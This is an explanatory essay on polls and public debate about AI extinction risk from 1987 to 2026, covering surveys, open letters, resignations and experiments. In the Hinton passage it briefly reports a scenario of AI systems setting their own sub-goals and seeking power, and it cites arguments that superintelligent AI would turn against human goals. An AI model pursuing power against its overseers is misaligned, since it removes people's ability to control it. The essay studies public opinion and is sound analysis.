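Pollsters asked whether machines would take people's jobs long before they asked whether they might end humanity. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time* dates American poll questions about automation at work back to the 1950s. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked the public eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated.

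In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans a broader question, whether AI would do society more good or more harm. Monmouth University repeated the question in 2015 and described the new answers as slightly more pessimistic. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% to 11%, while the share expecting equal amounts of both rose from 29% to 43%. The share expecting more harm than good rose only from 39% to 42%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

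### Asking about survival

The same 2015 poll included an early question about human survival. Interviewers telephoned 1,005 American adults from 30 March to 2 April and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four percent were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat), while 28% were not too worried and 27% were not worried at all.

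The interviews took place a few months after Hawking's warning on the BBC and the Future of Life Institute's open letter. There was no earlier poll with the same question, so nobody can tell whether the publicity had raised the figure. Worry was about as common among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI (44%) as among those who had heard nothing (47%). It varied more by education, from 54% of people with no more than a high-school education to 28% of college graduates.

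Three in ten people polled by Monmouth University had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", yet only 1% said they did not know how worried they were. Many of those who had never heard the term probably formed an opinion during the call, shortly after the interviewer had asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. The poll did not ask how likely the threat was or when it might come.

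The British Science Association published a similar result in March 2016. According to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), a YouGov poll with more than 2,000 responses found that 36% of people saw the rise of AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. In *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), Robohub criticized the association for not linking to the full survey. Readers therefore could not check the exact question or how many people were unsure.

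Robohub then added the 36% to the 64% of Europeans who were generally positive about robots in a 2014 survey, and remarked that this "just about accounts for everyone". The sum is meaningless because the two surveys asked different people about different things, and someone can like robots while fearing what AI may become.

In the same year, YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that only 5% picked robots or AI in 2016. The figure was still only 7% in early 2022, in a survey of 1,747 adults (YouGov, 2022). These results do not contradict the 36%, because a person may consider AI a threat and still think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely to cause human extinction.

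Based on the increases that YouGov reports, the share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022. Evidently, some people wanted a plan even though they did not rank AI among the most likely causes of human extinction.

In February 2016, the American television programme *60 Minutes* and the magazine *Vanity Fair* polled 1,021 adults by telephone on whether artificial or human intelligence was the greater threat to humanity. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) reports that 30% chose AI and about two in three chose human intelligence. Respondents could not answer that neither was much of a threat, or that both were serious ones.

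It is hard to know how earnestly people answered, because the poll also asked where they would hide from a robot army. The most common choice was the nearest military base, at 32%, while 14% said they would welcome their new overlords. When asked about fitting every AI device with an off button, 68% thought it was a good idea and 15% thought it was pointless because the machines would just turn themselves back on. Turing had mentioned the power switch as a safeguard in 1951, but Wiener and Good had doubted that it would be enough.

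Later American polls with different questions produced both higher and lower figures. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists an online poll from 2017 in which the firm Morning Consult asked 2,200 people whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. Half agreed and 31% disagreed. Yet 51% of the same sample supported AI research, so many people may have supported the research despite the danger they saw, or agreed with the statement without much thought. In 2018 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that 32% of 1,535 people thought AI was a threat to humans and 24% thought it was not, while the other 44% took neither side.

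In April 2019 the pollster Scott Rasmussen reported that 57% of American voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, according to the political blog Hot Air's *Poll* (2019). The other 43% disagreed, so unlike Brookings he reported nobody as undecided. The numbers from 2015 to 2019 can't be read as a rising trend, because no two of these polls asked the same question.

### Robots, jobs and daily life

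Most large surveys of the period did not ask whether AI threatened human survival, though people sometimes cite them as if they had. In 2017, for example, Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 Americans by mail. Inquirer's *Artificial intelligence sparks hope, fear shows US poll* reported that 79% thought AI had affected their lives positively so far, while 73% expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created and 63% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. In the foreword to their report, Northeastern University and Gallup wrote that most Americans agreed AI posed "a great threat to our economy".

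Pew Research Center also asked Americans in 2017 about a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs. 72% were worried and 33% were enthusiastic, and respondents could be both. In 2021, it asked 10,260 people about AI in daily life. According to AI Impacts, 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally. The 37% could include people whose concerns were as minor as annoyance with customer-service chatbots.

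European surveys concentrated on robots. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, found 70% of people generally positive about them in 2012 and 64% in 2014, according to Robohub. In 2014, 36% also thought a robot could do their job. As late as November 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) asked more than 4,000 adults in Britain about particular uses of AI. An advantage of this approach is that people are better at judging a use they understand than a machine nobody has built.

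### How Zhang and Dafoe built their survey

The survey behind Vox's January 2019 article was the fullest attempt before 2023 to measure the fear of catastrophe alongside people's other opinions of AI. Zhang and Dafoe had YouGov question 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Good Ventures, one of the organisations from which Open Philanthropy had grown, provided part of the funding. Zhang and Dafoe registered their planned analysis beforehand, which made it harder to search the results for something striking, and later published their data. These precautions were useful because the funders and researchers already took the danger of advanced AI seriously.

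YouGov matched its sample to census data, then weighted the answers by traits including region and 2016 presidential vote, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. These steps cannot correct for a trait nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology among people who take online surveys.

Some respondents also paid little attention. The researchers asked one group which of ten products use robotics, and about a third did not tick "industrial robots". People who finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly tended to tick fewer products. Half of all respondents finished within 13 minutes, although the questions covered global catastrophes, an arms race with China and the long-run future of humanity.

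Before asking about support for AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined AI as computer systems that do things usually requiring human intelligence. They then showed each person five examples, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included diagnosing skin cancer, translating languages and blocking spam, but no weapons. After this fairly positive introduction, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% did not know. Everyone saw examples from the same list, so the survey cannot show how much the examples raised support.

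A much larger majority of Americans, 82%, agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, while 6% disagreed. The statement named AI for some respondents, robots for others and both for the rest, but the wording made no detectable difference. In the European Union, 88% had agreed with a similar statement in 2017 and 7% had disagreed. Agreement was lower among Americans only because more of them answered "don't know" (12% against 5%). Among people with an opinion, about 93% agreed in both places.

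Agreement rose further in a follow-up that the same centre released in February 2023. But the statement is so mild that both people worried about spam and people worried about extinction will agree with it, so agreement is a poor measure of fear.

### A low place among global risks

At the very start of the survey, before defining AI, the researchers asked about possible disasters. They took 15 risks from a World Economic Forum report and showed each person five at random. People estimated the chance of each one happening within ten years and rated its impact from minimal (0) to catastrophic (4). The averages for eight of the risks come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*:

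| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather events | 65% | 2.73 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

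AI tied for the lowest likelihood score of all 15 and had the second-lowest impact score, above only the failure to address climate change.

The likelihoods are not believable forecasts. Added together, they imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within a decade, each seriously harming at least a tenth of the world's people. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents tended to choose the middle option, 40–60%. The ranking is more informative, but it measures only perception. Respondents ranked infectious disease fourth from the bottom for likelihood less than two years before the Covid-19 pandemic.

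AI's low average for impact also hides a division in opinion. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full results, in which 15% of those asked about AI called its possible impact catastrophic, about the same share as for conflict between major countries or a global recession. AI's average was lower because an unusually large share, 22%, thought the impact would be minimal or minor, compared with 6% for conflict between major countries.

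Zhang and Dafoe offered two explanations for the low ranking. Americans might not consider AI a major global risk, or they might expect the danger to come more than ten years later. The second explanation fits the more pessimistic answers respondents later gave about high-level machine intelligence. But it is hard to reconcile with their belief that such machines were fairly likely within a decade, unless they expected the harm to come some years after the machines.

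The survey also covered 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. People considered surveillance, fake content online, data privacy and cyber attacks the most likely to affect many Americans within ten years. The item closest to the fear of catastrophe was "critical AI systems failure", an accident that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. It ranked last in importance, averaging 2.47 out of 3, although the top item, privacy, scored only 2.62.

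Zhang and Dafoe reasonably inferred that respondents had marked such an accident down because they thought it improbable, since they can hardly have thought it would matter less than a leak of personal data. Even so, respondents put the chance that it would affect large numbers of people around the world at 58% on average, well above the 45% they gave for harmful consequences of AI in general. One kind of AI disaster cannot be likelier than AI harm of any kind, so respondents were using the percentages to express a rough level of concern.

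The researchers also tested whether a famous warning changes people's opinions. One group read Hawking's statement that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization", along with his hope that good management could prevent it. About 50% of this group agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, compared with 49% of those who read no warning. Each group had only about 500 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a single alarming quotation changes opinion much.

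### Good or bad for humanity?

Near the end, respondents read a definition of high-level machine intelligence and answered a question about its long-run effect on humanity. It began with "Suppose", so people who thought such machines would never exist could answer too. The weighted results were:

| Expected outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
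| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| I don't know | 18% |

More respondents chose a bad outcome (34%) than a good one (26%), but the largest group (39%) chose neutral or "don't know". On a scale from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad), the average answer was −0.17, slightly below neutral.

The worst option also covered more than extinction. Someone who expected a permanent dictatorship or economic collapse could choose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" without believing that everyone would die. In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe put quotation marks around only "extremely bad" and wrote that it would lead "to possible human extinction", which makes extinction sound more central than the original answer did.

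The 12% may undercount the people who were worried, because respondents had to pick the one outcome they expected and could not give the chances of several. Someone who thought that advanced AI would probably cure diseases, but that it had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, would naturally choose "on balance good" and be counted as an optimist, despite having good reason to worry.

Some people expected harm from the technology but did not oppose it. Although pessimists outnumbered optimists, more people supported developing high-level machine intelligence (31%) than opposed it (27%). The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives a correlation of 0.69 between expecting a good outcome and supporting development, where 1 is a perfect match, so most people's answers were fairly consistent. Some pessimists may have supported development because they wanted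 their own country to build a dangerous machine before a rival did, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

Men supported such machines more than women did, by 39% to 25%. The Center for the Governance of AI contrasted this with the claim, made by critics of the fear, that mainly men worry about advanced AI. Steven Pinker had attributed men's supposed worry to evolutionary psychology, and Kate Crawford to the privilege of not facing AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms. Support is not quite the opposite of worry, but the 2015 Monmouth University poll found more women than men very worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, by 20% to 12%.

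### Was the public "already worried about AI catastrophe"?

More Americans in the survey expected advanced AI to do harm than good, and about one in eight expected an extremely bad outcome. Vox's summary of these results was too strong. The researchers had asked what outcome people expected, not whether they worried about it, and the same people ranked AI near the bottom of a list of global risks.

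Vox could have found better support for its headline in older polls. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans said they were at least somewhat worried about AI threatening the existence of the human race, which is nearly what the headline meant. That was still a minority, and Monmouth did not find a majority until it asked again in 2023 (Monmouth University, 2023). Until then, it would have been accurate to write "many Americans" rather than "the American public".

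None of these polls measured how much the issue mattered to people compared with the economy or their own health. Someone may tell an interviewer that AI could wipe out humanity but rarely think about it.

### The forecast for 2028

Zhang and Dafoe reported that the median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

The median of 54% is partly a result of how the researchers coded the answers. People chose among seven ranges, and the researchers counted each as its midpoint, so 40–60% became 50% and 60–80% became 70%. The researchers gave the 13% who answered "I don't know" the average of everyone else's answers, which was 54%. About 48% of respondents had chosen ranges counted as 50% or less, and 39% had chosen ranges counted as 70% or more, so the median fell among the "I don't know" answers. Among people who gave a forecast,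 the median was the 40–60% range.

The correction does not change the overall finding. The researchers also fitted a smooth curve to each person's three forecasts and averaged the curves, a method that another team had used for AI experts. By this method, the public expected a 50% chance by 2026. The experts, who had considered a stricter definition, expected a 50% chance by 2061. In a smaller pilot in July 2017, with a definition based on the intelligence of an average person, Americans gave a median chance of 44% by 2027.

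The public's dates, which could easily seem naive in 2019, look much better in December 2026. AI systems now outperform most people at a wide range of computer work, including programming and mathematics. But the definition covers almost *all* economically relevant tasks, exempting only those that law or custom reserves for people. It therefore includes nursing, plumbing and cleaning, which people still mostly do. The 2028 forecast has two years left, and because it gave a probability of about one half, the outcome alone can't prove it right or wrong.

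If the public's forecast proves closer than the experts', knowledge of the technology will not be the main reason. When the researchers asked which products used AI, only 36% of people picked Google Search and 29% picked Google Translate, though both used it. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 50% by 2028, about the same as everyone else.

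## How did extinction become a subject of general news and politics after 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks millions of people were talking to it. Until then, human extinction had come up in news about AI mostly when a celebrity mentioned it. In 2023, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies raised it themselves, in statements short enough for politicians to quote.

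### From a pause to a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, published a much sharper one on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to write shared rules that made such systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

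When Kahn (2023) covered the letter in Fortune a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The number eventually reached 31,810. Unlike the 2015 letter, which had asked for research and required no sacrifice from the industry, this one asked companies to stop doing something.

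The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also whether machines should spread propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs. Their notes cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of language models. A person worried about any one of these problems could therefore sign the letter.

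At the start of May, Hinton left Google. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) said that warning about AI had become "a popular pastime" among public figures, but that insiders' concerns drew particular attention. Hinton's research on neural networks had made systems like ChatGPT possible, so critics could not credibly claim that he did not understand them.

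Geoffrey Hinton explained his change of mind in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He said that many copies of a digital system can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if whenever one person in a group of 10,000 learned something, all the others knew it too. He thought chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be". In his nightmare scenario, a leader such as Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own sub-goals, and gaining more power becomes one of them. Omohundro had used the example of a chess robot to make the same point fifteen years earlier, to a far smaller audience.

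Hinton was 75 when he left Google and said it was time to retire. He called the company "very responsible", so his departure was less of a protest than it may have looked. He opposed stopping AI development because he expected more benefits than risks in the short term and thought China would take the lead if the United States stopped. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him and LeCun, had signed the pause letter.

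On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that both men could sign. It calls on the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, along with work on pandemics, nuclear war and other large risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the organisers explained that they wanted to open up discussion and that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

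The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. For the first time, the people in charge of building the most advanced systems had signed a statement that used the word "extinction". Signing committed them to little, since the one-sentence statement contains no probability, date or policy.

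The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", was a stronger claim than the sentence itself. Someone could think extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to prioritize it, for instance because so few people work on preventing it.

### What politicians did with the sentence

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. It took up a few lines of a long speech that also covered Ukraine, migration and EU enlargement (von der Leyen, 2023). She then urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act soon and called for an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. She also announced that AI start-ups would get access to Europe's supercomputers, which would help them build AI faster.

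Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it six weeks later. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) placed the loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people they did not need to lose sleep over it. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models but declined to "rush to regulate". The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented the experts' comparison as Sunak's own warning and left out his reassurance.

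On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted representatives of 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed some of the danger to problems of control and of "alignment with human intent", a specialists' phrase. China and the United States, though rivals, had both accepted an official text that presents losing control of AI as a real possibility.

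The declaration, which 28 governments had to agree on, does not mention extinction, although two leaders had used the word in speeches, which were not binding. Its longest list of concerns includes fairness, privacy and bias, and the governments commit to cooperating, doing research and meeting again.

### A blunt book and a broad coalition

Yudkowsky had worked on the subject for more than twenty years and had no patience for diplomatic language. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) brought the argument to general readers on 16 September 2025. Nate Soares is the president of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently clever AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. The book's title presents extinction as the certain result of building one, whereas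 the signatories of 2023 had called it a risk.

According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who worry about AI disagree about tactics. Some prefer a moderate message that keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI's leaders chose to be blunt because they thought the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone stated the case plainly. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions and help for reading groups.

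The book became a New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian put it on their lists of the best books of the year. Its sales show that people wanted to read it, but not whether they agreed with it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubted that talking about extinction could build a movement. They argued that it had failed to mobilise people for long, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommended talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

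On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its introduction lists concerns that begin with people becoming economically obsolete, continue with lost freedom and dignity, and end with extinction, so a signatory could object to superintelligence without expecting it to kill anyone.

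Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. Others included Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI and the actor Stephen Fry. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures and later 134,015, about four times as many as for the pause letter. Anyone could sign online, so the total shows how far the appeal spread but cannot replace a poll.

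Russell, who signed, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes him as describing it as a simple demand for adequate safety measures. He was right that the prohibition could end, but the statement requires public support as well as safety. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be harmless, the ban would remain until the public wanted it built.

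### The resignation post of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself.

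Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Axios reported that Coxon's announcement had drawn over 110 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the number for a safety researcher's earlier resignation from OpenAI. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can produce several, so fewer people must have read the thread. Still, no open letter had reached an audience that large. A week later, newspapers as far away as India ran profiles such as the Free Press Journal's *Meet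 Jacob Coxon* (2026).

Hubinger's estimate was not unusually high for the field, and Hinton and Amodei had already given similar figures. But Hubinger's timeframe fell within most readers' lifetimes, and his job was to prevent the outcome he described.

News reports lost some of the detail. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported on the San Francisco site SFist that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, but the headline left this out and changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which passed on a BBC report, kept the "more than" but gave the figure as the chance that AI *could* kill everyone, which concerns what AI will be able to do, while Hubinger was estimating the chance that it happens.

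Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Axios described the alarm in Washington as "slowly intensifying", and noted that Americans had already been turning against AI over other issues, namely jobs, electricity bills and data centers.

### Why does 10% sound like an alarm?

Most percentages in daily life come from counting. If an engineer says a part fails 10% of the time, somebody has tested many parts and a tenth failed. Nobody can count extinctions, so a researcher's p(doom) expresses a degree of belief.

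Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment will be manageable, with a 1% risk of extinction, and a 20% chance that it will be very hard, with a 50% risk. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108, or about 11%, though she does not believe the risk is 11% in either case. The estimate mostly reflects her uncertainty about which case is true. A colleague who changed the 20% to 5% would arrive at about 3%.

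In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that journalists and other outsiders hear none of this. When the head of alignment at Anthropic puts the risk at 10%, they assume it is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting such events. Waiting won't test the estimate much either, because humanity's survival to 2036 would fit an estimate of 10% about as well as one of 0.1%.

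Gold is right about the false precision, but outsiders still have good reason to be alarmed. Axios compares the estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Learning that the figure expressed uncertainty would not reassure the passengers. Makers of aircraft and drugs have to show that a product is safe before selling it, so not knowing is a reason to wait. In a world of eight billion people, a 10% chance of extinction also corresponds to an average of 800 million deaths, and an estimate a hundred times lower would still correspond to eight million.

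Researchers who discuss extinction from AI among themselves are used to asking how likely it is, but most other people who hear their estimates ask why anyone is still building AI.

### Is it marketing?

Many people suspected a commercial motive. Axios reported that critics saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion. The suspicion is understandable, because a technology that could end humanity must be extremely powerful, and investors value powerful technology. Strict rules may also suit large companies, which can more easily afford to comply than small rivals can.

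Marketing by AI companies does not explain where the fear came from. Good and Wiener published their warnings decades before any AI company existed, and Yudkowsky's institute was warning about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic was founded. Hinton left Google partly to speak more freely, and Coxon attacked two companies that had employed him. Hubinger said his employer had no plan for controlling its intended product, which would be an odd way to promote it. Axios also pointed out that influential people in AI had been saying much the same for years.

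The objection is stronger against how companies act on a fear they sincerely hold. Amodei responded to the resignation by saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He then published a plan to keep building, which paddo complained about. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 and carried on. A company that issues a warning without changing its plans gives up little, and it may gain a reputation for honesty. None of this shows whether the danger is real, because a company can profit just as easily from a warning that is true.

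### Does it distract from present harms?

In June 2023, shortly after the one-sentence statement, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The critics worried that governments and newspapers have limited attention, and that if they focused on a hypothetical superintelligence, they might neglect existing problems such as job losses and biased software that rejects job applicants.

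Those who raised the alarm usually answered that people can worry about both extinction and more immediate harms. The pause letter also covered propaganda and jobs, and when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate problems. But their concern for these problems does not show whether warnings about extinction made readers worry less about them.

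Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact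 would be.

If the critics were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than people who had read nothing. The differences between those two groups were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
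| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all the effects were zero, about three of 69 unadjusted tests would produce *p*-values below 0.05 by chance.

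Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the critics' distraction argument predicts. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, is the best support for the argument among these results, but it narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines about extinction did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still considered the immediate harms more likely.

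The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or jobs, at least in the few minutes after they read the headlines. They cannot show how ministers divide budgets or how editors fill the limited space on a front page, which was a large part of the complaint. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Gilardi said that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

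### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines convey little of an argument that fills a book. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear the full case at a Harvard book talk. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought at the beginning and end of the event.

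They asked people to choose, from seven ranges, the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was, because the ranges are so wide that it jumps 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one step. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The share who agreed with the 2023 statement about a global priority was already 93%, which left little room for an increase, and it rose to 96%.

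How much people moved depended on how much they had known beforehand:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about it.) It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since the material was new to them. The experts' decline comes from two people. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of argument may have changed how much they thought they had known.

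Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend a talk with such a title are not typical, and the starting median of 50% supports this. The results cover only half the audience. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left unimpressed, the final figures are too high. Kestin and Soares were also studying their own event, one as speaker and the other as moderator.

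The biggest gap is the lack of a control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would, and anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but an audience swayed by a good speaker would also feel more confident. Kestin and Soares could have separated these effects by randomly assigning some volunteers to a talk by a critic and asking everyone again a month later.

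## Has public worry grown since 2023, and who worries most?

To find out whether a country has become more worried about AI, pollsters need a tracking question, one they repeat in the same words over time. Our World in Data's *Data update* describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare, because most surveys give only a snapshot. Some series have barely begun, such as that of the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which put its core questions on AI to 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and to 1,320 in June and July.

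The most useful poll series on the fear of extinction is YouGov's, which has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race".

### From 46% to 36% and back

YouGov (2023) surveyed a very large sample and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Another YouGov poll, in November 2023, found 43% (YouGov, 2023). *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, Nanji's summary for marketing professionals, reported that the figure had fallen to 36% a year later. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025) and was 45% the following spring (YouGov, 2026).

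| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

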